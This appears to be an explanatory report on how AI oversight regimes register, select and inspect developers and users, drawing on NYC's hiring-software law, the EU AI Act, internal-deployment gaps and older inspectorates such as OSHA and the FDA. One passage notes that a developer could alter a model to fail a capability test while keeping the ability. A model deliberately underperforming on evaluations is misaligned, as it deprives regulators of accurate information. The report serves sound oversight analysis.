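# Inspection Coverage and the Selection of Audited Facilities in AI Oversight

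## How an inspection regime can miss a violation

An inspection regime sends outside examiners to some of the firms, sites or products covered by a set of rules to check whether they comply. Food agencies, factory inspectorates and nuclear safeguards bodies work this way, and few of them examine everything they oversee. Governments are now building similar arrangements for artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

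A *licensing regime* is a set of rules that reserves an activity for those who register, obtain approval or meet set conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs one for medical devices. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how manufacturers must register with the agency and list a device before they sell it. Devices with a higher risk of injury may also need approval before sale and a factory inspection. Some authors would extend licensing to AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) and *Certified Safe* (2024) both discuss official approval of the most capable models before release. Guha and colleagues use "licensing" only for regimes in which officials review applicants before granting permission, and treat registration as closer to ticking a box, though they note that the two often blur. The difference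 matters little for who gets inspected, since both give the authority a list of those who have registered or applied.

The *register* is the list of regulated parties, or their sites, that the regulator knows about. Inspectors choose which sites to visit from this list, so they will miss a firm that isn't on it unless a complaint or an accident reveals it. An *inspection* is an examination by a public authority or a treaty body. An *audit* is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of the regulated party, often a private one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for audits in which private assessors with access to non-public information check AI developers' safety and security claims.

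A written request for information falls short of an inspection. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers a misnomer in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary tool. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

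*Inspection coverage* is the share of regulated parties, or of their sites or models, that inspectors examine in a given period. The *selection rule* is the procedure for choosing which ones they examine.

### What there is to inspect in AI

An examiner who comes to an AI developer can look at quite different things:

- the company, through its safety policies, its records of decisions and interviews with its staff;
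- a data centre, meaning the chips and the work they are doing;
- a training run, the computation that produces or further trains a model;
- the model itself, as a set of parameters and as something to test;
- a deployed system, in which a model works together with the software, filters and tools through which people use it.

A clean result for one component of an AI system does not carry over to the rest. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an examiner tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. In their account, risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it to the public.

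A coverage figure means little unless it states what was counted. Suppose a regulator visits all five of its licensed developers and tests one of the ten models each developer runs. It has covered 100 per cent of the developers but only 10 per cent of the models.

### The four steps

Inspectors will find a regulated party's violation only if the party is on the register, the regulator selects it for inspection, the inspectors examine the item that contains the violation, and they recognise the violation. Older regimes and early experience with AI provide examples of failure at each step.

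Registration can fail even where nobody has much commercial reason to hide. A 2020 US executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first declined to classify its facial scanning of travellers as AI, and the system stayed off the public inventory until after academics had pointed out the omission. An earlier attempt at such an inventory took about thirty Stanford students more than a year, partly because officials across hundreds of agencies had very different ideas of what counted as AI.

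Inspectors can miss violations because of how they select what to check, as happened with food labelling in the United States. The FDA could examine the label of any product on store shelves, but it had cut back its random sampling. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

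An inspector can also visit the right company and examine the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* identifies unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the developer's own offices, as a way around an approval regime. An inspector who tests only the public product would miss it. Findings can also become outdated, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

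Recognizing a violation is probably the hardest step in inspecting AI. Guha and colleagues point out that machine-learning research has no agreed standard for measuring a property such as catastrophic risk. They also note that further training, better prompts or added tools can raise a model's abilities after a regulator has judged it below a threshold. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could alter a model to fail the test while keeping the ability. Detecting ordinary error and detecting deliberate deception take different amounts of work, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues grade audits by level of assurance.

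None of the four steps includes punishment. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must report their results to a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials, which found that almost 55 per cent violated the reporting rules. Outsiders had detected these violations, but officials had avoided imposing any penalty, even though late reporting could cost a sponsor thousands of dollars a day.

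### The arithmetic of detection

The *detection probability* is the chance that inspectors find a given violation in a given period. It is the product of the chances at the four steps:

P(detected) = P(registered) × P(selected | registered) × P(examined | selected) × P(recognised | examined)

The upright bar means "given that". All four chances refer to violators, and each is conditional on success at the step before. The third, for instance, applies only to violators that are on the register and that the regulator has selected. A regime that visits a quarter of its licensees gives a violator a 25 per cent chance of a visit only if violators are as likely to be chosen as other licensees.

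Take an invented regime in which the four chances are 0.8, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7. Then

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07

and a violation has a 7 per cent chance of coming to light in the period. The table follows 1,000 violators through the same invented regime.

| Step | Chance of passing it | Violators remaining | Violators lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 0.8 | 800 | 200 |
| Selected for a visit | 0.25 | 200 | 600 |
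| Relevant item examined | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Violation recognised | 0.7 | 70 | 30 |

If the regulator doubles the number of visits, the chance of selection rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the other factors stay the same, and detection rises from 7 to 14 per cent. If it visits every licensee, detection reaches its maximum of 28 per cent. Of the 1,000 violators, 720 still escape detection, including 520 whose premises an inspector has visited.

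Even the doubling in detection depends on the extra visits being as thorough as the old ones. A regulator with a fixed staff may have to shorten each visit to make more of them. If this halves the chance of examining the relevant item, from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of detection returns to 7 per cent, even though the regulator's published coverage figure has improved.

Repeated annual inspections raise the chance of detection, but by less than they would if each year's 7 per cent chance were independent, because some failures recur. A firm that is off the register this year will probably be off it next year, and inspectors who look at the same items with the same methods will keep missing what they missed before. Suppose that only the choice of firms changes from year to year, by lot. A registered firm then has a 94 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years, but the ceiling of 28 per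 cent still applies, so detection over the decade comes to about 26 per cent. With independent chances each year, it would be 52 per cent.

The ceiling also gives a rough guide to which improvements could help most. In the invented regime, a perfect register would multiply detection by at most 1.25, perfect recognition by about 1.4, perfect examination by 2 and full coverage by 4. This regulator therefore has the most to gain from visiting more facilities, while one that already visits every facility would have to improve the other steps.

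### Why it matters who chooses

The public often also uses inspectors' findings to judge how well an industry complies. This works only if the inspected facilities resemble the industry as a whole, which can be relied on only if they are selected independently of what their operators know about themselves.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 registered firms are in violation and that inspectors have time for 250 visits. If the regulator chooses firms at random, it can expect about 50 of them to be violators, a rate close to the true 20 per cent. If firms volunteer instead, and 30 per cent of the compliant ones and 5 per cent of the violators come forward, inspectors will visit 240 compliant firms and 10 violators. Coverage is still 25 per cent, but only 4 per cent of the visited firms are in violation, so an outsider who treats them as a representative sample will think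 compliance is far better than it is. Each violator's chance of a visit also falls from 25 to 5 per cent.

A regulator that sends inspectors where it suspects trouble also ends up with an unrepresentative group, this time with too many violators. This distortion is easier to correct because the regulator knows its own selection rule. If the rule is based on recorded facts, such as a firm's size or past accidents, and gives every firm some known chance of a visit, a statistician can reweight the results. Reweighting can't correct for a firm's private knowledge of its own conduct, because nobody outside the firm can observe it.

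The same reasoning applies to which items are inspected within a company, and when. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers who let outsiders see non-public information usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Even a completely accurate assessment therefore gives little evidence about the models and months that the developer did not offer for inspection.

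### Two populations

AI regulators face two populations of very different size. The smaller consists of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general models. *Certified Safe* attributes the small number of such models to the large investments they require. Frontier developers are also fairly easy to find. The research group Epoch AI listed models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, by examining known developers such as OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance and then searching benchmark leaderboards for strong models from lesser-known ones. Even the wider class of general-purpose model providers looks small enough for an authority to visit every company. One set of the AI Office's August requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

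Many thousands of EU firms use AI systems, and the number is growing. About 20 per cent of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, gives 7.7 per cent for 2021. Many of these firms will use AI for tasks that no rule restricts, but some laws do bind firms that only use AI, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

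In the EU, most oversight of AI systems in use falls to national authorities, which are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point, which was due in August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

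An authority can inspect every frontier developer, so detecting their violations depends on what inspectors examine and whether they understand it. For users, detection depends mainly on the chance of being selected. In a hypothetical case, an authority that oversees 20,000 users and has staff for 200 visits a year would find 1 per cent of violations if it selected users at random, even with a complete register and inspectors who missed nothing.

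## Which AI developers and users get onto the register

The 1 per cent in that example depended on a complete register. Suppose the authority knows of only 10,000 of the 20,000 users and still makes 200 visits. Each registered firm now has a 2 per cent chance of a visit, and unregistered firms have none. If violators are equally common in both groups, the authority still finds 1 per cent of violations. If only a tenth of the violators are registered, it finds 0.2 per cent.

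The damage from an incomplete register depends on who is missing. AI laws define the parties they bind by computing power, revenue or the purpose for which people use a system. To identify those parties, an authority relies mostly on the parties themselves, who either have a duty to notify it or just judge for themselves whether the law applies to them.

### Thresholds and notification

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb is

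training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

Developers can calculate training compute before they start training, which makes the threshold practical but also lets them plan a run that stays below it. The threshold also misses models that perform unusually well for their size, and it may miss those that gain abilities after training, a problem that Guha and colleagues raised about capability tests. Training compute also has little to do with how a firm uses a model, so an employer that uses a small, cheap model to help reject job applicants will never meet a compute threshold.

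Some laws add a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but places its heavier duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act also use revenue thresholds. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and the threshold spares start-ups. But it can also miss a laboratory that trains a very capable model on investors' money before it has sold anything.

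Regulators can compile a register by requiring developers to report models that reach a threshold. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even if the provider hasn't reported it, but officials would first have to learn that the model exists. A search like Epoch AI's would miss a model that nobody outside the developer had tried.

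When a law's coverage depends on how people use a system, there is usually no number to check, and each party decides for itself whether the law applies to it. New York City has the best-studied example.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city enacted it in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it.

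An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent audit of the tool for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit centres on the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds a low one.

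The definition of a covered tool leaves considerable room for interpretation. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the agency's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

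The law covers an employer that rents screening software and gives its score 40 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 35 per cent and the CV 25 per cent. It doesn't cover an employer that rents the same software but gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 35 per cent, and never lets the score overrule anything. An applicant to both firms can't tell which one is covered, because that depends on how each firm describes its own deliberations. The law also puts duties only on employers, though most of them lease the software from vendors who know far more about how it works.

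### What researchers could see from outside

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites for evidence of compliance. They found that 18 employers (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3 per cent) had posted a notice to candidates.

Wright and colleagues explain that this result can't be read as 95 per cent non-compliance, because an employer might have no posted audit for several reasons. It might not use such a tool, or it might use one but have concluded that the law doesn't cover it, or never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might have had the audit done and kept the result private to limit its legal risk, or posted it where the students didn't look. A missing notice on the website also proves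 little, because employers can notify candidates by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, because they don't know which employers it covers.

The survey is consistent with very different compliance rates because the researchers knew of no reliable figure for how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. Assuming that only covered employers post audits and that the students found every posted audit, the 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 employers used a covered tool, but 9 per cent if 200 did.

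Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit may supply evidence for one. No federal body had promised to protect employers who published. This incentive may also explain why 96 per cent of the impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Employers with worse figures could have decided they were out of scope, or chosen not to publish. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

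A longer search found more audits but did not solve this problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants. The gap is only suggestive, because much of that software may not do anything the law covers.

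The agency kept no public repository of audits, so six researchers had to search careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and the work took them hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the older one. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data.

Even the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found had gaps. Many lacked demographic data on some applicants, and the researchers showed that accounting for those applicants could often put the tools below the four-fifths threshold. Some audits used test data instead of the employer's own records. A central register with a fixed format would have preserved each year's results and made these weaknesses easier to spot.

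### What the city found

The city relied mainly on complaints to learn of violations. In testimony to the City Council, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection described an "education-first approach" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. Complaints would likely be few even if violations were common, because job seekers learn about the software from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law sends no notice.

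In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The auditors tested the complaints route by calling 311, the city's public helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the auditors' calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

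The agency had also carried out one proactive review, of 32 companies, and identified one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the public posting. The state auditors counted separate issues rather than companies, and nobody has confirmed them all. If all 17 were real and included the agency's one case, the agency identified about 6 per cent of them. It had made little use of its own formal procedure for such reviews or of the technical experts in the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

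The agency took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed companies with published audits. An employer that had not published an audit therefore could not be selected. The one proactive review covered only employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them, so it could not have found any that had wrongly decided it did not.

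The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it cited limited resources as its reason for relying on complaints. Given how it had looked for violations, the lack of evidence means little. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, set up a way to find violators without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found. The accepted measures should help the agency recognize violations by employers it already knows about, but they do little to help it find other employers.

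Sources disagree about whether the agency had the power to look further. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not give it the power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the commissioner's general power to issue subpoenas, which somewhat supports the auditors' view.

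### What changed in 2026

The agency that the Comptroller criticized has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in early 2026. WilmerHale reports that the agency plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450. In September Levine announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, to help build cases, which will make it harder for the agency to claim that it lacks technical skill.

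On 1 October the department and two other city agencies issued a policy statement on algorithms. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that the statement warned companies they can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. Five days later the mayor announced a bill, the POWER Act, that would let individuals, workers and non-profit groups sue over unlawful practices. Private suits could lead many more people to look for violations, but applicants would still need some sign that software had screened them.

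Another proposal, a bill that a council member introduced in May, would create an AI oversight office within the department with an online complaint portal, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. None of these measures creates a list of employers that use covered tools, and all of them leave employers to decide whether they are in scope.

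The city government has a similar weakness in tracking its own use of AI, because it relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes this reliance in an account of a separate state audit.

Other states have tried wider definitions. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes draft rules in Illinois that would require a notice whenever an employer uses AI to influence or facilitate a covered decision. An employer couldn't escape these rules by giving the interview slightly more weight than the software. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is more open to dispute. Both states emphasize notices rather than bias audits. A wider definition makes it harder to claim an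 exemption in good faith, but the authority still depends on employers to come forward.

### Self-assessment in the EU

The AI Act treats uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk, and providers of systems for these uses must meet a long list of requirements. But a provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

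This resembles the discretion New York employers have, except that an employer there leaves no record when it decides the rules don't apply to it. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. This gives the authority a list of providers claiming the exemption, from which it could choose some to check. A provider can still misjudge its system or fail to register, but an inspector could discover a false entry.

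Nobody yet knows how well this works, because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules and there is no record of how providers use the exemption when those rules bind them.

### Frontier developers and the models they keep inside

Frontier developers are few and mostly well known, which makes the companies easier to register than their models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the AI Act, SB 53, New York State's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January. It examines how each treats *internal deployment*, in which a developer uses a model only within its own organisation.

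SB 53 does not require the developers it covers to register. California learns about a developer when the developer publishes or files something, such as its quarterly summary of risks from internal use. If a company wrongly believes it is below the thresholds, it files nothing, and the state has no list that would show it is missing. This probably matters little for a well-known company, but it matters more for one that has few customers or is close to the compute or revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act does require developers to register, which gives the state a list of companies but not of the systems they run internally.

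| Law or bill | How the authority learns of a developer | Models used only inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer notifies the Commission, which can also designate a model itself | Apparently covered once in service for the developer's own use; systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt |
| California's SB 53 | No registration; the developer's own publications and filings | Covered, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition |
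| New York's RAISE Act | The developer registers | Covered, with the same undefined terms; the register does not list internal systems |
| Federal bill | No register; officials must already know whom to ask | No enforcement until the developer releases the system externally |

Internal models can be riskier than the public versions. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal system read proprietary code, write experimental code or launch training runs. When something goes wrong with a public chatbot, customers, journalists and competitors notice. Kwon and Casper point out that information about an internal system gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. They describe the result as circular, because overseers need information that they could get only through oversight.

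The federal bill is the clearest example of this circularity. It would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, which is more than most regulators can expect to get. But officials would have no reason to demand them from a company that used a dangerous model only internally.

The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include an internal coding assistant, but it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that helps engineers build the next model could fall under either provision, and the developer will be the first to decide which applies. Providers also decide when a change to a model is "material" enough to require a new assessment. Internal systems can change continually, without the fixed versions that customers expect, so a register entry could become outdated without anyone breaking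 a rule.

A register of companies is a weak substitute for a register of models. An authority that knows all the frontier developers can ask each for a list of its internal systems, with their uses and permissions, but it would depend on honest answers. A false statement to a regulator carries legal risk, and a former employee could expose it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report problems, but according to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act does not.

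### The case for a short register

There are good reasons to leave many parties off the register. Registration costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one, particularly if it must pay a lawyer to work out whether an ambiguous definition applies. Revenue and compute thresholds spare most small firms that expense and keep the list short enough for the authority to work through.

Inspectors' time is the stronger consideration. An authority with 40 inspector-weeks a year and ten frontier developers to watch can give each developer four weeks. If a new law adds 390 small companies and the authority divides its time equally, each company gets a tenth of a week, or half a working day. That might be enough to check a posted notice, but it is far too little to examine a frontier developer's safety testing. If the greatest harm would come from the original ten developers, the longer register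 has made the public less safe.

The authority need not divide its time equally among the companies on its register. It can keep a long register and inspect only a small part of it closely, and each entry can be just a company's name, the system it uses and the purpose. This seems to be the better arrangement for AI users. A list of all employers using hiring software, including those that claim to be out of scope, would have let New York's agency draw its 32 companies from all of them, even if it never visited most.

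The case for a short list is stronger for developers, because few companies can train the most capable models. The thresholds for inclusion need regular revision as training becomes more efficient, and a power to designate developers below them would catch some of the exceptions. A longer list would do little about internal models, because most of the developers that have them are already on the short list.

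## What share of regulated sites inspectors visit

In most regimes, inspectors visit only a small part of the register each year. The same two numbers that give the coverage also give the average interval between visits:

average interval in years = number of sites ÷ inspections per year

A regime with 10,000 sites and 500 inspections a year has a coverage of 5 per cent and an average interval of 20 years. These figures somewhat overstate coverage and understate the interval, because inspectors return to some sites several times and the formula counts each return as a visit to a new site.

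### American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in the United States, together with states that run their own approved programmes. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, OSHA reports 30,283 federal and 38,335 state inspections in fiscal 2025, a total of 68,618.

The number of workplaces is less certain. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives more than 8 million. The trade union federation AFL-CIO puts it at 12 million in its 2026 report on workplace deaths, which EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* summarises. Depending on the count, coverage is 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, and the average interval between inspections is 117 to 175 years. For federal inspectors alone, the AFL-CIO calculates an interval of 191 years, up from 84 years in 1991.

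The interval has grown because there are more workplaces and fewer inspectors. In 1991 there were 1,953 federal and state inspectors for 6.5 million workplaces. By fiscal 2025 there were 1,651 for 12 million, or about 7,300 workplaces each. An inspector averages about 42 inspections a year, so visiting every workplace annually would take nearly 290,000 inspectors.

Federal coverage is set to fall further. OSHA planned 20,855 federal inspections for fiscal 2026 and 22,040 for 2027. At the 2026 rate, if the number of workplaces stays the same, the AFL-CIO's estimate of the time needed to inspect every workplace once would rise from 191 years to about 277. The agency also wants its inspectors to spend part of each visit advising the employer, which may help small firms but leaves less time for other visits.

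Inspection rates vary widely around the average. OSHA expects 70 to 80 per cent of its 2027 inspections to be *unprogrammed*, meaning that inspectors respond to an event such as a complaint, a death or a serious injury. That leaves about 4,400 to 6,600 *programmed* inspections, which the agency plans itself. The AFL-CIO's calculation implies about 5.8 million workplaces, so a workplace with no complaints, deaths or serious injuries would wait roughly 900 to 1,300 years on average for an inspection. Programmed inspections also go mainly to dangerous trades, and about half of all federal inspections in 2025 were in construction. A building contractor might reasonably expect an inspection at some point, unlike an accounting firm, which will probably never have one.

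OSHA does not always inspect a workplace, even after a severe injury. Employers must report amputations and hospital admissions, and in 2025 OSHA followed up 3,444 such reports with an inspection and 9,334 with a "rapid response investigation", in which the employer looks into the cause and reports back. Inspectors visited in about 27 per cent of these cases.

A simple count of visits would also reward inspectors for choosing easy ones. OSHA therefore scores inspections on an index that gives more weight to complex cases. In 2025 it missed its target for the number of inspections by about 4 per cent but beat its target on the index by 39 per cent. An AI regulator's visits could range from checking a posted notice to weeks of model testing, so a weighted count would be more informative than a simple one.

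The harm that low inspection coverage allows is hard to measure. According to EHS Today, 5,070 workers died of traumatic injuries in 2024, but nobody knows how many of those deaths an earlier inspection would have prevented. The extent of underreporting is somewhat clearer. Employers recorded nearly 3.1 million injuries and illnesses, while the AFL-CIO estimates the true number in private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million. Few employers can expect an inspector to check their injury records, which OSHA also uses to choose some of its targets.

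Workplaces have become safer despite low inspection coverage. By OSHA's figures, deaths at work fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023. The agency credits its own work and that of employers, unions and safety professionals. The decline of heavy industry must also have helped, but the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

### Foreign drug plants

The FDA has far fewer sites to cover, but many of them are abroad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2010 that the FDA had 3,765 foreign drug plants on its list and made 424 inspections of them in fiscal 2009. At that rate, 11 per cent a year, inspecting every plant once would take about nine years. The law at the time required the FDA to inspect each domestic plant every two years but set no interval for foreign ones, so staff went to domestic plants first. In 2012 Congress replaced these rules with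 a risk-based schedule for both domestic and foreign plants.

In 2010 the FDA might never have inspected 64 per cent of the foreign plants on its list. By 2016 the GAO put that share at about a third, or 1,000 of some 3,000 plants. Then the pandemic stopped most travel. The GAO found in 2024 that in fiscal 2023 the FDA still did 36 per cent fewer drug inspections, foreign and domestic combined, than in 2019, largely because it was struggling to keep experienced investigators. If the number of plants stayed the same, a drop of that size would lengthen the average interval between inspections by 56 per cent.

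In 2024 the Associated Press compared the FDA's inspection records with its register and found that the agency had not inspected about 2,000 plants since before the pandemic. These made up 42 per cent of the registered plants it had previously inspected. Most of the 2,000 were in the United States, but more than 340 were in India and China.

Two cases show how unsafe drugs can reach patients from plants the FDA has not inspected. In 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, was linked to dozens of deaths in the United States. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient, because it had confused the plant with a similarly named one in its database. In 2023 an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from eye drops killed four people and caused others to lose their sight. The drops came from an Indian factory that the FDA first inspected after the outbreak had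 begun. An earlier visit might have found the unsanitary conditions that inspectors later recorded there, though a visit several years earlier might not have.

Richardson and Snow (2026) also note in *One Day at a Time* that the FDA has historically given foreign firms more notice of inspections than domestic ones. According to the GAO, this notice could be as long as 12 weeks, whereas American plants usually get none. Twelve weeks is long enough to clean a production line, repair equipment, coach staff and rewrite or destroy incriminating records. Advance notice therefore makes inspectors less likely to find violations, even though the share of plants they visit stays the same.

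The FDA's office in India tested the effect of inspecting with little or no notice in 2014 and 2015. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent. The test compared periods and had no controlled design, and the agency may have chosen worse plants during the pilot. If short notice did cause a rise of that size, it would help the FDA as much as a large increase in visits.

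Advance notice makes foreign inspections easier to arrange. The inspector needs a visa, a driver and often an interpreter, and the plant has to be running on the day of the visit. Richardson and Snow describe how these requirements hampered the FDA's plan, announced in 2025, to make more unannounced visits abroad. The FDA kept its inspectors in that year's staff cuts but lost many of the people who arranged their travel. It has since been testing one-day visits to low-risk plants, which would let an inspector see several on one trip.

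### Exported goods and AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive goods, including the most advanced AI chips. Its officers visit foreign buyers to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. Some of these *end-use checks* take place before the bureau grants a licence and others after the goods arrive.

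The bureau made about 1,500 of these checks in 2023, a record at the time. Nobody keeps a list of all the foreign sites that hold controlled American goods, so neither the share of sites visited nor the average interval between visits can be calculated. As a rough comparison, the bureau handled around 40,000 licence applications a year in the early 2020s, or about 27 for each check, and most exports need no licence.

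The bureau has relied on about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad for most of this work, with help from other embassy staff and visiting teams. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which smugglers were thought to be sending AI chips to China. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that officials learn little from the checks. Chips are also easy to move, so a clean check shows only where they were that day.

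An end-use check depends on the host government as well, since American officials have no right to enter a company's premises in another country. In China the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits under an understanding reached in 2004, and it can delay them. Under a policy the bureau adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau can put the foreign company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days the bureau can move the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from most controlled goods.

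The pressure seems to have had some effect. In December 2022 the bureau took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because their government had not allowed checks. The policy works on a government that wants its companies to keep buying American goods, and Russia by then had little of that trade left to protect. The policy has no effect on buyers the bureau doesn't know to check.

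### Inspectors who stay

Some regulators keep their inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant in the United States. They have offices at the plant, can enter the control room without an escort, and read the operators' logs daily. Specialists from regional offices join them for subjects such as fire protection. The NRC moves these inspectors to another plant after some years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

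The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, similarly keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year round. In 2012 it had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

These regulators can keep inspectors on site permanently mainly because they oversee so few sites. The United States has a little over 50 operating nuclear plants, so placing two resident inspectors at each takes just over 100 people. Placing two at each of the 12 million workplaces under American safety law would take 24 million, or roughly one for every six or seven workers. A single site could also cause very great harm, since a reactor accident could force the evacuation of a region and a big bank's failure could set off a financial crisis.

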